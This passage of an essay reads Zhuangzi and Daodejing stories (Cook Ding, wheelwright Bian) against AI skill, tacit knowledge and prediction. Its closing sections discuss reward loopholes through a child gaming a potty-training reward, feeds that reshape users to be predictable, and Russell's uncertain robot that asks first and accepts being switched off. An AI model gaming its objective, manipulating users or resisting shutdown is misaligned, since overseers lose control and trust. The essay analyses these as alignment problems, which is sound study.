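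Ding's way of working is hard to reconcile with a general hostility to tools. Teschner and Tomasi present him as a model of efficiency, since he meets no resistance and so gets the most from the least effort. Zigong values the same kind of efficiency. Ding's story is also in chapter 3, an inner chapter, so it probably has a better claim than the gardener's to represent Zhuang Zhou's own views. But Ding's efficiency comes from years of practice, and his knife, like the gardener's jar, works only when moved by hand, so the story supports manual skill more than it supports machines.

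In *The Unskilled Zhuangzi*, Schwitzgebel doubts that the inner chapters value skill very highly. In chapter 1, a weasel that is good at catching mice dies in a trap, while a yak that can't catch mice does well. Schwitzgebel accepts that the Cook Ding story presents Ding's skill as admirable, but he suggests that readers might do better to imitate the knife. The knife lasts because it does almost nothing, but Ding has attracted a ruler's attention, which is dangerous in the *Zhuangzi*. This reading is ingenious, though Ding himself attributes the knife's long life to the way he uses it.

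### The intelligent knife

*The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) starts from the principle that people should not do everything that AI makes possible. Wang and Zhang, both philosophers of technology at Dalian University of Technology, imagine a knife that can see through an ox to the narrowest gap between its bones and then make the cuts by itself. It works faster and more neatly than Ding and hardly wears down. Anyone who looked only at the carved ox would let the knife replace Ding.

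Wang and Zhang argue for keeping Cook Ding, first because the knife would be very expensive. To use it efficiently, its owner would need a steady supply of cattle from many places at one slaughterhouse and a way to send all the beef out again. When it broke down, people would have to repair it, which would also be expensive. Wang and Zhang doubt that it makes sense to spend so much money and energy on a job that a person already does well. They add that Ding's work is efficient and beautiful, and that it also gives him pleasure and keeps him healthy in body and mind.

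The article claims elsewhere that AI cannot match human intuition, but the example doesn't need this claim, since the imaginary knife already carves better than Ding. The question is whether a better result is enough.

### The small dao and the great dao

Wang and Zhang answer by distinguishing a small dao from a great dao. The small dao concerns only the worker, the tool and the object, and Ding follows it when his knife slips between the joints. The great dao also includes society, nature, ethics and the worker's health, and following it means finding the way of working that suits all of these together. Guiding technique by the dao means judging a tool by the great dao, so the intelligent knife could still fail even if it were perfect by the standard of the small dao.

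Ding says he loves the dao, but then talks only about hollows, gaps and knots, which belong to the small dao. Wang and Zhang credit him with work that suits local conditions, saves money and protects the environment. The closest support for this in the story is that Ding has used one knife for nineteen years, while a cook who replaced his every month would have used 227 more. Wang and Zhang also don't discuss the ox, even though it seems to be part of nature.

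Wang Qian had drawn this distinction before their article, in a 2009 book, and Li Hongwen borrowed it from there to criticise biotechnology. Li quotes the Confucian *Analects* on the "small dao": minor arts have something worth seeing, but they may bog a person down on a long journey, so a gentleman doesn't practise them.

The principle that the dao should guide technique is not unique to Daoism. Chen Wanqiu and Liu Zhijun (2008), in *Driving Technology with Ethics*, place it at the centre of Confucian thought about technology, and add that Daoists, Legalists and Mohists had their own versions. One of their examples illustrates the great dao better than Ding does. Bai Gui boasted to the Confucian philosopher Mencius that he controlled floods better than the sage king Yu. But Yu had led the water to the sea, while Bai Gui had sent it into the neighbouring states. Mencius condemned Bai Gui's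 method for the harm it did to those states, even though it worked for Bai Gui.

Teschner and Tomasi think that truly efficient action needs no such limit from outside. They point out that a spoon makes a poor weapon, so its inefficiency keeps people from misusing it. But Ding's knife would make an excellent weapon, so Wang and Zhang are right to want a wider standard. The difficulty is deciding who gets to apply it. Chen and Liu quote a passage from the *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic, that prescribes death for people who confuse the public with strange devices. They conclude that the principle helped technologies that served the state and the people's livelihood, but restricted inventors and held back technical progress overall.

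### The farmer and the brush

Wang and Zhang also imagine a farmer who has handed every stage of cultivation to AI and only presses a switch, if that. They ask whether he is still a farmer, whether this is the happiness he should be looking for, and whether he will now have to go to a gym. Moderate farm work would give him fresh air, exercise, closeness to nature and a sense of achievement, and in their view AI can provide none of these.

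This describes farm work on a pleasant morning, but the work can also ruin a person's back, and Wang and Zhang themselves want technology to free people from heavy labour that damages their health. The example is a better argument for gardening than for limits on farm machinery, because the farmer could let his machines run the farm and keep a vegetable plot for the exercise, though he might miss the feeling that somebody needs what he grows.

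Their other example comes from Carl Mitcham, an American philosopher of technology who took an interest in Chinese calligraphy. Mitcham said that a child who practises with an ordinary brush feels in touch with tradition, as if she were holding her ancestors' hands. If she were given an AI brush that writes beautiful characters by itself, whose hand would she be holding?

The MIT Media Lab's ColloGraphy project suggests one answer. Small motors move the tip of one brush to follow the turning of another, so the person holding it feels a second writer's movements. People who tried it found it playful and enchanting, but remarked on how little control they had. A machine can therefore convey another person's movements, at least when a living writer is holding the other brush. But the remarks about control support Mitcham, because a child learns calligraphy by moving the brush herself.

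The brush is a stronger example than the knife because nobody needs the characters a child writes for practice. A machine that writes them for her defeats the purpose, whereas an intelligent knife that did Ding's work would still provide beef that people want to eat.

### What Wang and Zhang would have people do

Wang and Zhang want experts to assess each line of AI development while it is still only a possibility, and to halt some lines. They expect engineers, managers and officials to pay most attention to the benefits. Scholars in the humanities and the public care more about the morality but may miss where the problem lies in the technology. So they want engineers and ethicists to do the assessment together. They would let machines take over human abilities gradually, with ethical review of risky projects.

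Wang and Zhang also want people to watch for early signs of harm, because damage to human abilities builds up unnoticed and may be hard to reverse by the time it is obvious. One sign is the number of children who need glasses after years of looking at screens. Another is an application that clearly benefits its company but doesn't seem any easier or safer to its users, while it keeps asking them for personal data and liability waivers. A consumer agency could already use that second test. Wang and Zhang also advise everyone to keep a "psychological distance" from AI, which means remembering that it is a tool and finding other ways to live and work when necessary.

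Assessment in advance is harder. Wang and Zhang themselves say that the effects of AI are much less predictable than those of older technology, so a panel that met before anyone had built the product would often be guessing. They also don't name a line of development that the panel should halt. The intelligent knife is the obvious candidate, but they mostly ask questions about it.

### If the knife became cheap and clean

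Most of those questions depend on the knife being expensive. If in ten years it cost no more than an ordinary kitchen knife, ran on a small solar panel and rarely broke, the objections about price, energy and repair would disappear. So would the one about transport, because a village butcher could buy the knife and nobody would have to send cattle to a distant slaughterhouse. The transport objection applies equally to a big slaughterhouse full of human butchers, which needs just as many cattle. New devices often become much cheaper, so an argument against the first model may not apply for long.

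Ding's health and pleasure would still count, and so would the skill he could pass on to an apprentice. The story contains another reason, which Wang and Zhang don't use. Lord Wenhui learned how to nurture life by listening to Ding, and he would have learned nothing from a knife that carved the ox perfectly. Someone who bought the knife could also carve effortlessly from the first day, but without the state of mind that Slingerland describes, which took Ding years to reach.

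The occasion may matter too. Wang Yubin, in a new interpretation of the story, places the scene at a sacrifice to the gods of the soil and grain, while Slingerland imagines the consecration of a bell. The Zhuangzi mentions neither. But if Ding was taking part in a ritual, his audience wanted more than meat, and a host could reasonably insist on a human butcher, much as a couple might want a person to conduct their wedding.

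These are good reasons for Ding to keep his own knife, but much weaker reasons to stop other people from using the new one. A town might have one Ding and twenty ordinary cooks, who hack at bones all day and go home with sore wrists. A ban on intelligent knives would protect Ding's pleasure, but the other cooks would still have sore wrists and everybody would pay more for food. Wang and Zhang judge the work by the man who does it best, though even in the story most cooks lack his skill.

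Ding could answer that the new knife affects him whether or not he buys one. If everyone eats cheap machine-cut beef, nobody will pay him. He could still carve oxen as a hobby, but he would no longer be needed, and that is a real loss. But the town could hire him for festivals or pay him to teach, which would burden the other cooks much less than a ban on the knife.

### The reply from labour

Wang and Zhang's view of labour offers them a better reply. They follow the Marxist tradition and hold that labour made human beings what they are and remains essential to them. Technology should remove harmful work and create better work, but people who gave up labour entirely would be alienated from their own nature and lose the basic abilities they need to run a society and look after themselves. If their automated surroundings then began to damage justice, nature or culture, they might be unable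 to put things right. On this view, skills like Ding's matter even to people who don't use what those skills produce.

Qiu (2022), in *The Aesthetic Connotation of Techniques Associated with Tao*, similarly reads the story as a picture of labour whose ultimate goal is spiritual freedom and pleasure. On this reading, the town should try to make the other cooks' work more like Ding's instead of protecting one Ding. An intelligent knife might even help, if it did the hacking and left them time for something they could do well.

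The claim about human nature is the weaker part of the reply. Retired people and small children do little labour in the usual sense and are no less human. Wang and Zhang's aim of guaranteeing that people "have their uses" also fits poorly with the *Zhuangzi*, which has many stories of trees and people who live long lives because nobody has a use for them.

The fear that people will be unable to put things right is more serious, and it depends on neither Marx nor the *Zhuangzi*. Studies of endoscopists have produced conflicting results, so little is known about how quickly such abilities fade. But this fear supports a narrower limit than a ban. A society needs enough people who can keep its food supply, hospitals and power stations going when the machines fail, and it can pay them to stay in practice. For butchery, Ding might teach a few apprentices in each region while everyone else bought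 the intelligent knife.

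## What machines are said to lack: the wheelwright and dim knowledge

Wang and Zhang suppose that an intelligent knife could carve an ox better than Cook Ding, and argue for keeping Ding anyway. Other writers doubt that a machine could match a master's skill. Their favourite passage is about a wheelwright.

### The wheelwright and the duke

In chapter 13 of the *Zhuangzi*, Duke Huan is reading at the top of his hall while a wheelwright named Bian chips at a wheel below. Bian puts down his mallet and chisel, walks up and asks what the duke is reading. The duke says he is reading the words of sages, and admits that the sages are dead. Bian tells him that the book is therefore only the dregs of the men of old. The duke orders him to explain himself or die.

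Bian answers from his own trade. If he chips too slowly, the chisel slides, and if he chips too fast, it jams in the wood. He feels the right speed in his hand and responds from his heart, but he can't put it into words. He can't teach it to his son, so at seventy he is still making wheels. He reasons that whatever the sages couldn't pass on died with them too.

Bian knows how to make a wheel but can't fully put that knowledge into words. Philosophers, following Michael Polanyi, call this tacit knowledge. A former carpenter explains the difficulty in the Association for Asian Studies' *The Wheelwright and the Butcher*. The edge of a solid wheel is round but the grain of the wood runs straight, so the angle between them keeps changing. A hard blow straight into the grain can shear off a chunk and ruin the wheel, while a blow straight across it makes only a small, useless dent. No book could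 prepare a beginner to carve a perfect wheel at the first attempt, any more than a book could enable someone to sit down and play Chopin.

*What is the Wheelwright Bian Story About?* (De Reu and Hong, 2019) argues that Bian's trade is an analogy for ruling and that skill is not the story's main subject. The word for "books" occurs twenty times in the *Zhuangzi*, eight of them in chapter 13, which criticises advisers who want rulers to govern by texts about rewards, punishments and virtue. On this reading, a ruler should keep still and leave such details to his ministers, and no book can convey how to do that. The analogy still needs Bian to be right about wheels, so the story can also be used to discuss skill. But Bian's claim is about what words can convey, and he never says that only a human being could have the knack.

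The South China Morning Post column *How Taoist teachings can expose the hype and pretensions of artificial intelligence* uses Bian against computers. On the columnist's reading, the *Zhuangzi* portrays human intelligence as practical experience and bodily skill, which root a person in the world and enrich him. The columnist argues that computers cannot capture this, "perhaps even in principle". The column's examples of AI are spam filters and assistants such as Siri and Cortana, which are older than today's chatbots. It also quotes Bian as saying that he can explain the work to his son but can't pass on the skill. In the Chinese text on the Chinese Text Project, he can't explain it either, so he could give a programmer very little to work with.

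### Rules and examples

For decades, many AI researchers interviewed experts like Bian, turned their answers into rules and had a computer apply them. Bian's argument is a serious objection to this method, because a computer can't use an instruction like "not too slow, not too fast". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to the AI of his day on similar grounds, because he thought experts see what a situation calls for without working through rules. *Perception, Reason, and Intuition in the Development of Expertise* (2024) finds close similarities between Dreyfus's account of expert perception and the *Zhuangzi*'s account of mastery.

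A system that learns from examples doesn't need Bian to explain his skill. Suppose engineers put sensors on his chisel and record thousands of strokes, noting the angle of the grain and the force of each blow. A program starts with arbitrary numbers and predicts a force of 70 units for a stroke where Bian used 40. The training procedure adjusts each number slightly to bring the prediction closer to 40, then goes on to the next stroke. After many rounds, the predictions may be close to Bian's strokes even at grain angles missing from the recordings. The engineers still couldn't say what the rule is, because they would find a long list of numbers inside the program.

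An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, points out that deep learning made most of its early advances where knowledge is tacit. People recognise faces and objects without being able to say how, so programs designed by hand fail at these tasks, while programs that learn do well. The wheelwright's argument therefore explains why hand-designed programs failed, but gives much less reason to expect programs that learn to fail.

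Dufresne, in *The Illusion of Teaching and Learning*, takes the story to mean that a teacher cultivates habits in a pupil instead of handing over knowledge. Bian's son would have to learn by using a chisel and spoiling some wood, which is closer to how a program learns than to how the duke does. Bian's skill will die with him, but engineers can copy a trained program's numbers into a second machine without understanding them. The copy might need more training if the new machine had a longer arm or a blunter chisel, but the skill would transfer between identical machines without any verbal explanation.

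Robots have had some manual skill of this kind for years. In 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand that had learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube by practising in simulation, though it finished the hardest scrambles only about one time in five. Ordinary software chose which faces to turn, but nobody wrote rules for the fingers. *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) mentions driving as another skill that people once thought uniquely human and machines are learning. Neither example proves that a robot could carve a wheel as well as Bian. Wood is harder to work with than a cube because a bad blow can't be undone and no two planks are alike, but apprentices face the same difficulties.

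Bian's complaint partly fits language models, which learn largely from what he calls dregs. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that intelligence comes before language in people, while a language model has nothing underneath the language. Models have since done much better on that exam. A model that had read every woodworking manual would still be in the duke's position when it came to wheels. But developers also train models on pictures, and let them attempt problems and learn from the results, which Bian would have to count as a sort of practice.

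### Effortless action and machine learning

Some writers go further and find a Daoist ideal in the way machines learn. In *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, excerpted by Big Think, Anna Greenspan, Bogna Konior and their two co-editors say there is arguably a Daoist attitude that sees technology as consistent with the way. They describe effortless action, usually illustrated by Cook Ding, as "arguably aligned with bottom-up trends in machine learning", and compare it with findings in neuroscience about intelligence that works without consciousness. At the start of the book's introduction, *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations* (Urbanomic), they ask whether the way might be consistent with the evolution of machines, and leave the question open.

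"Bottom-up" means that a system's structure comes from its data rather than from a designer's rules, as in older programs. A learning system finds regularities already in its examples, much as Ding cuts where the ox already has gaps. Once trained, the system can also respond immediately, as Ding does when the work is going well.

Training is harder to describe as non-action. Engineers choose a quantity to minimise, then use a great deal of electricity adjusting billions of numbers to reduce it. The comparison also leaves out the state of mind that Slingerland emphasises, since a system could copy all of Ding's movements without it.

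*Dao De Jing*, an online "cyber commentary" on the *Daodejing*, pushes the comparison too far. It says that non-action "maps precisely" to designing systems with minimal intervention. It makes the same claim about the uncarved block, the *Daodejing*'s image of simplicity, and regularization, a technique that discourages a model from fitting every accident in its data. But engineers impose regularization deliberately and tune its strength to get the result they want, which looks more like carving. The commentary does raise a good question that anyone who favors bottom-up learning should answer: what if the order that emerges is harmful? A hiring system that learns from biased records, for example, reproduces the bias by following the patterns in those records.

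### Dim knowing

In *Can a Machine Flow Like Dao?* (2021), Robin Wang aimed to bring Daoist philosophy into discussions of the challenges of technology. The chapter first appeared in a Chinese collection that the Berggruen Institute announced in 2020. In a short essay, *The Bright Machine and the Dim Human* (April 2026), she proposes a specific difference between people and machines.

She starts from a line in chapter 41 of the *Daodejing*, "The bright Dao appears dim." She argues that AI systems are built to maximise clarity, reducing uncertainty and treating ambiguity as noise. People, in her view, are capable of "dim knowing": they can hesitate, notice when an explanation would distort its subject, and leave a meaning open. She doesn't regard this as ignorance because people do it voluntarily, and she writes that machines "cannot choose to dim themselves".

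This is mostly wrong as a description of how language models work. A model learns by predicting the next word of a text, giving every candidate a probability. Its penalty is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next word. Suppose a sentence about a funeral is equally likely to continue with "grief" or "relief". A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of about 0.69 either way. A model that gives one word 0.99 and the other 0.01 gets a penalty of 0.01 half the time and 4.61 the other half, or 2.31 on average. Training therefore favours the model that keeps the ambiguity when the text is ambiguous.

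Models can also decline to answer. In 2025 OpenAI compared two of its small models on a test of obscure facts. The older model, o4-mini, almost never declined and got 75 per cent of the questions wrong. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, looks dimmer and wiser by Robin Wang's standard, because it declined about half the questions and got 26 per cent wrong, while answering nearly as many correctly as o4-mini.

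Language models don't always judge well whether they know something. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many other contributors, introduced Humanity's Last Exam. The models of the time did badly on it, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the problem to scoring. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right should then always guess, because guessing earns 0.2 points on average and declining earns none. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would lose 0.6 points on average, and the model should decline to answer.

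So part of the essay still holds. Robin Wang is right that people reward brightness, but they do so through the tests they set and the products they like to buy, and they could change both. A company that wanted its chatbot to hesitate more could train it to.

She could answer that a trained hesitation isn't a choice. Then no score could prove her wrong, since her claim is about what lies behind the behaviour. But people also learn when to hesitate, for example from parents who tell them not to ask a widow how her husband died, so training alone can't disqualify the machine. She would need to say what else a choice requires, and chapter 41 is little help with that. The line describes how the way looks to others and doesn't contrast it with any other kind of mind, so a machine that knew a lot and didn't show it off would fit the line rather well.

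AI is already dim in another, less flattering sense. Wang and Zhang complain that it often works as a "black box" whose inner workings people cannot follow.

### Fast and slow thinking

Wang and Zhang draw the line elsewhere, using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. They write that AI simulates only some functions of the brain's left hemisphere, which they match with System 2. They assign intuition, imagination and inspiration to System 1, and think AI cannot replace these even in principle. They identify these powers with the heart-mind, and their modern Cook Dings include the expert who can tell from experience why complicated software has failed.

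The history of AI does not fit well with the idea that AI is all left brain. Kahneman's examples of System 1 include noticing that a face is angry and finishing a familiar phrase, while multiplying 17 by 24 uses System 2. Neural networks could recognise faces and finish phrases before they could do arithmetic reliably. The first popular chatbots wrote passable poems but got long multiplications wrong, and researchers added slow, step-by-step reasoning later. Wang and Zhang's source for the left-brain idea is a newspaper article from 2016. Software is no longer a safe example either, since AI systems now perform at the highest level in programming contests.

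Mathematics has provided a harder test of the claim about creativity. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, and it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Checking a proof is purely slow thinking, but finding one involves choosing among far more possible next steps than anyone could try, and mathematicians usually say they rely on intuition to pick a promising one. Either Claude has something that serves the same purpose as intuition, or slow thinking can succeed without it. In both cases the proposed limit fails, at least for mathematics. Some human intuition did go into the proof, because Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted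 in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The proof doesn't answer Bian, because mathematicians can write down every step of a proof and he couldn't write down any of what mattered to him. Perception is a fairer test of his kind of knowledge, and AI is less impressive there. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but the same five averaged 85.8 per cent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

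Wang and Zhang are partly right, since AI is now better at proof than at interpreting pictures. But the difference is one of reliability, and a system that is right 96 times in a hundred doesn't lack the ability in principle. The researchers also kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the results exaggerate how often AI misreads an ordinary picture. And people don't rely on a flash of intuition to count the mugs without steam, since most of us would go along the row with a finger.

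Wang and Zhang use the supposed limit to dismiss the fear that AI might one day become conscious and creative, copy itself and rule over people. They say this fear comes from misunderstanding how AI works and turning it into a god. Noema reports similar doubts among many Chinese philosophers, who don't expect machine intelligence to exceed that of humans. But this reassurance depends on the limit, which has already failed in mathematics. The mathematical proof doesn't show that AI will rule anyone, but it removes one reason for being sure that it won't. The argument also assumes that a ruler needs intuition. A credit model has none, yet a loan applicant it turns down has to live with its decision. Wang and Zhang themselves warn that people who rely too heavily on computer logic may gradually lose their own will and obey whatever the algorithm decides, which would be a kind of rule by AI even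 if the AI were nothing like a god.

### The feel of the chisel

Claims about what machines can't do soon go out of date. On SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, nine ordinary people averaged 83.7 per cent. Its makers used to state on their website that people beat every model, the best of which had scored 81.9 per cent, but they have now crossed the sentence out. Lowney advises against drawing yet another line between people and machines, and would rather look for human freedom and creativity in what people share with other beings.

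In a second paper, in *Polanyi's Relevance for the Future of Philosophy*, Lowney (2026) connects tacit knowing with having a body. On this view, Bian's knack includes what it is like for him to feel the chisel bite, as well as his ability to make round wheels. The columnist's claim that skill enriches the person who has it is also about the person, so a robot that carved better wheels wouldn't refute it. Robin Wang's dim knowing also makes more sense on this view. A chatbot can give a widow a short, tactful reply, but if a friend sits with her and says nothing, she knows that somebody who could have spoken is holding back for her sake.

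Wang and Zhang offer a related thought experiment in which a brain in a vat receives all the information it needs to inherit a culture and believes it is taking part in that culture. They expect readers to deny that the brain has really inherited anything. Since it has all the right experiences, the missing element must be contact with actual people and things. Bian's son might lack that contact too if he learned to carve from a perfect simulator and never stood in his father's workshop.

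None of these claims can be tested by setting a machine a task, so benchmarks can't refute them, but this also limits their use. They can't help a wheelwright predict whether he will have a job next year, or help a government judge whether AI is safe. Nor do they show that machines feel nothing. In the story of the happy fish, Huizi asks Zhuangzi how he can know what fish feel, since he isn't one. The same question applies to anyone who is certain that machines have no experience.

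They do bear on which tasks people should keep doing themselves. If the duke bought a machine that carved perfect wheels, he would have no practical reason to keep Bian, but Bian's son would still have a reason to learn the craft if he wanted to understand what his father meant.

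## Paul D'Ambrosio on prediction and control

Paul D'Ambrosio, an American philosopher at East China Normal University in Shanghai, objects to what people want from AI, so his criticism could still apply however much the machines improve. In an article of September 2025, he describes AI as the latest form of an old wish to know, predict and control the world.

He finds this wish among the people who build the technology. Mark Zuckerberg told Stephen Hawking he would bet that some mathematical law governs whom and what people care about. Jeff Bezos wrote in a letter to Amazon's shareholders that there are better and worse answers, and that "math tells us which is which", though he went on to defend decisions that data can't settle. The attitude is common enough, and D'Ambrosio sees it spreading to romance, parenting and criminal sentencing.

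### Predictions that help themselves come true

D'Ambrosio starts with film recommendations. If someone has watched *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and *Madame Bovary* on Netflix, it will probably recommend *Emma* next. A friend might recommend *Emma* because the viewer likes period romances. On D'Ambrosio's account, Netflix's algorithm recommends it only because people who watched the first two films tended to watch the third.

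He is more interested in what the algorithm predicts, which is that she will click on *Emma* if Netflix puts it in front of her, not that she will go looking for it. Suppose 20 viewers in a thousand would have found the film by themselves, and 200 click when it appears on their home screen. The forecast that one viewer in five will watch is correct, but Netflix caused 180 of the 200 viewings by acting on that forecast.

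The same loop does more harm in policing. D'Ambrosio relies here on Sarah Brayne, who has studied predictive policing and calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy. If two districts have equal amounts of crime but the police have patrolled one twice as heavily, they may have recorded twice as many offences there. A program trained on these records sends two thirds of the patrols to that district, and officers again record twice as many offences there. The new data match the old, so nobody discovers that the districts have equal amounts of crime.

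In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a further step, in which algorithms that select social media content to get clicks learn to change users so that their clicks become easier to predict.

Better measurement can expose some of these loops. For example, Netflix could hide *Emma* from a random group of viewers, and the police could send some patrols out at random. D'Ambrosio agrees that people can reduce such biases, though he thinks they can never remove them all. Judges in some places must look at sentences that an algorithm suggests, and reformers want the suggestions to be fairer and easier to inspect. D'Ambrosio would first ask why a court should have these suggestions at all, which is a fair question even if the algorithm has no bias.

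### The *Daodejing* on fixing what is good

His Daoist argument begins with chapter 2 of the *Daodejing*. Once everybody knows the beautiful as beautiful, there is already the ugly, and the same is true of the good and the not-good. The sage therefore practises non-action and doesn't try to bring about something already labelled good.

Chapter 18 applies a similar suspicion to particular virtues. It says that humaneness and duty appear when people abandon the great way, filial piety when families lack harmony, and loyal ministers when the state is in confusion. These were Confucian virtues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Daoism* presents both Daoist classics as sceptical responses to a dispute between Confucians and their rivals, the Mohists, over which man-made guidance people should follow. D'Ambrosio compares the Confucian programme with AI because both promise to make people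 easier to know, predict and control.

The lines in chapter 2 could be a remark about words. "Tall" means little unless something is short, but calling one child tall doesn't make her brother any shorter. D'Ambrosio needs a claim about behaviour, that people who fix on one thing as valuable start to neglect or despise the rest. This is often true. A school that judges itself by its exam results may well drop music, though nobody there has anything against it.

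Chapter 18 offers him weaker support. It treats talk of virtue as a symptom of trouble, and removing a symptom doesn't necessarily cure the illness. A company with a charter on fair algorithms may have had trouble with unfair ones, but scrapping the charter wouldn't make its algorithms fair. The chapter works better as a warning against treating a charter as proof of fairness.

D'Ambrosio admits that the *Daodejing* makes predictions too, such as the forecast in chapter 57 that more laws will bring more robbers. He regards these as loose guides and thinks people do better with them when they don't try to make them precise.

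### "AI itself is an ethic"

D'Ambrosio claims that "AI itself is an ethic" because, like an ethical theory, it settles in advance what counts. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, knows before she hears about a case that results will matter and motives won't, while a deontologist, who judges by duty, knows the reverse. An AI system's designers give it an objective, a quantity to maximize or minimize, and whatever doesn't affect that quantity makes no difference. D'Ambrosio thinks people who want ethical AI miss this when they try, as they usually do, to add an ethical theory to it. Someone who programs honesty into an AI system is adding one way of deciding what matters to a system that already has another.

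D'Ambrosio's best example is differential privacy, a mathematical definition championed by the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth. It compares what someone could learn from an analysis with and without a given person's data. If the difference is tiny, the analysis has protected her privacy. Suppose a medical study finds that smokers develop a certain disease, and an insurer who knows that she smokes raises her premium. By this definition, the study did not harm her privacy, because it would have reached the same result without her. The definition is useful, including to hospitals, but it leaves out much of what she means by privacy.

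So every system embodies choices about what counts, and calling it objective hides them. D'Ambrosio goes further and argues that AI leaves little or no room for ambiguity because it consists of mathematics. That doesn't follow, because a system made of mathematics can still represent something ambiguous. A phone stores a photograph as numbers, and the photograph can still show an expression that nobody knows how to describe. A language model can give equal weight to two readings of a sentence.

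The narrower claim also applies to D'Ambrosio, who values openness above control and so has an ethic of his own. He would probably accept this. He says it would be absurd to give up categories, and he reads the opening of the *Zhuangzi* in the same spirit. In that passage, a small bird laughs at a gigantic bird for flying so far. D'Ambrosio points out that the gigantic bird, which readers tend to side with, sees little except blue from its height. Neither bird sees everything, and each gets into trouble only if it forgets this.

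### The girl who gave her brother water

This problem arises in alignment whenever somebody has to write down a goal. D'Ambrosio illustrates it with a story from the economist Joshua Gans's *An Economist's Guide to Potty Training*. Gans was toilet-training his son and recruited the boy's four-year-old sister to help. Both children got a sweet whenever the boy succeeded. This worked very well until their parents found the girl giving her brother lots of water.

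She had met the terms of the reward. Brian Christian, who writes about alignment, suggests a penalty that exactly cancels the gain, so that filling up her brother would earn her nothing. D'Ambrosio objects that this fixes one mechanism with another, as engineers do with AI. If a face-recognition system fails on darker faces, they add more such faces to the training data. He grants that such repairs can work, but he thinks loopholes always remain, and that a system far cleverer than a four-year-old could find disastrous ones.

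Gans's own account is more favorable to mechanisms than D'Ambrosio's use of it. During her own toilet training, the girl had learned to hold back so that one trip became three and earned her three chocolate frogs. Her parents gradually withdrew the frogs, and she carried on without them. This suits D'Ambrosio's argument well. With the boy's night training, however, the parents first rewarded dry training pants in the morning, so he changed into a fresh pair. When they required the same pair, he took it off before going to sleep. On the third attempt they rewarded what they had wanted from the start, a night without accidents, and after some months this worked well enough. Gans compares the process to programming a computer.

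The parents had advantages that an AI developer may lack. They could find the hidden pants, each failure only meant some laundry, and they were much smarter than the child. The story supports D'Ambrosio's worry about powerful AI mainly if developers lack these advantages.

### A machine that stays in doubt

Russell proposes to prevent loopholes by no longer giving machines a fixed goal. Instead, a machine should aim only to realise human preferences, start out uncertain what these are, and learn about them from what people do. D'Ambrosio thinks that such a machine can't find loopholes because it has no goal to maximise. This gives the proposal too much credit, because realising human preferences is still a goal and a machine might misread the behaviour it learns from.

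The doubt changes how the machine acts. For example, a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old letters. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the owner would be pleased, which it values at 10, and a 30 per cent chance that she would be heartbroken, which it values at minus 20. Throwing them out without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If it asks first and she says what she really wants, it throws them out only when she would be pleased, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, so it asks. A robot that was certain what she wanted would gain nothing by asking. The uncertain robot would also let her switch it off, for the same reason that it asks.

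People also give wrong answers. If the owner does so one time in five, asking is worth 4.4, still more than the 1 from acting alone. But if the robot is 99 per cent sure that she would be pleased, acting alone is worth 9.7 and asking only about 7.9, so the robot acts without asking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove more generally that a machine will always leave the decision to a perfectly rational person, but can be relied on to leave it to someone of ordinary, limited rationality only if it explicitly tracks its own uncertainty about what that person wants.

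This looks much like the humility D'Ambrosio wants. Russell says that people can't always put their values into words. He also reports that a machine will tend to leave alone the parts of the world whose value it doesn't know. A Daoist would have little reason to object to this "minimally invasive" behaviour.

D'Ambrosio nevertheless suggests two changes. The machine should *remain* uncertain, not just start out uncertain, and it should enhance people's preferences instead of maximising their realisation. The first change needs qualifying, because Russell points out that doubt has no effect on a decision if no evidence could reduce it. If the owner has died and left no instructions, the robot acts on the average of 1 and throws out her letters, just as a machine with a fixed goal would. Doubt makes the machine humble only if someone can still reduce it. D'Ambrosio's suggestion makes better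 sense if it means that the machine should never treat what it has learned as final, since people change their minds and a preference it learned last year may be out of date.

The second change is riskier, because enhancing somebody's preferences could mean improving them, and a machine that improves what people want resembles the feed that makes its users easier to predict. Perhaps he only means that the machine should help without trying to maximize everything. That would be closer to the spirit of the *Daodejing*, but he doesn't explain.

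D'Ambrosio also objects that people have bad preferences and conflicting ones, and Russell lists both among the open problems. Benavoli and colleagues add that people can't always rank two options, although companies often train language models by making people pick the better of two answers. A woman who has to choose between living near her daughter and living near her oldest friends may pick one on Monday and the other on Friday. A machine that assumes she has a ranking will treat her as unreliable, which gives it less reason to defer to her. The mathematical remedy is to let her say that she can't compare the two, which allows for the kind of ambiguity that D'Ambrosio says mathematics excludes.

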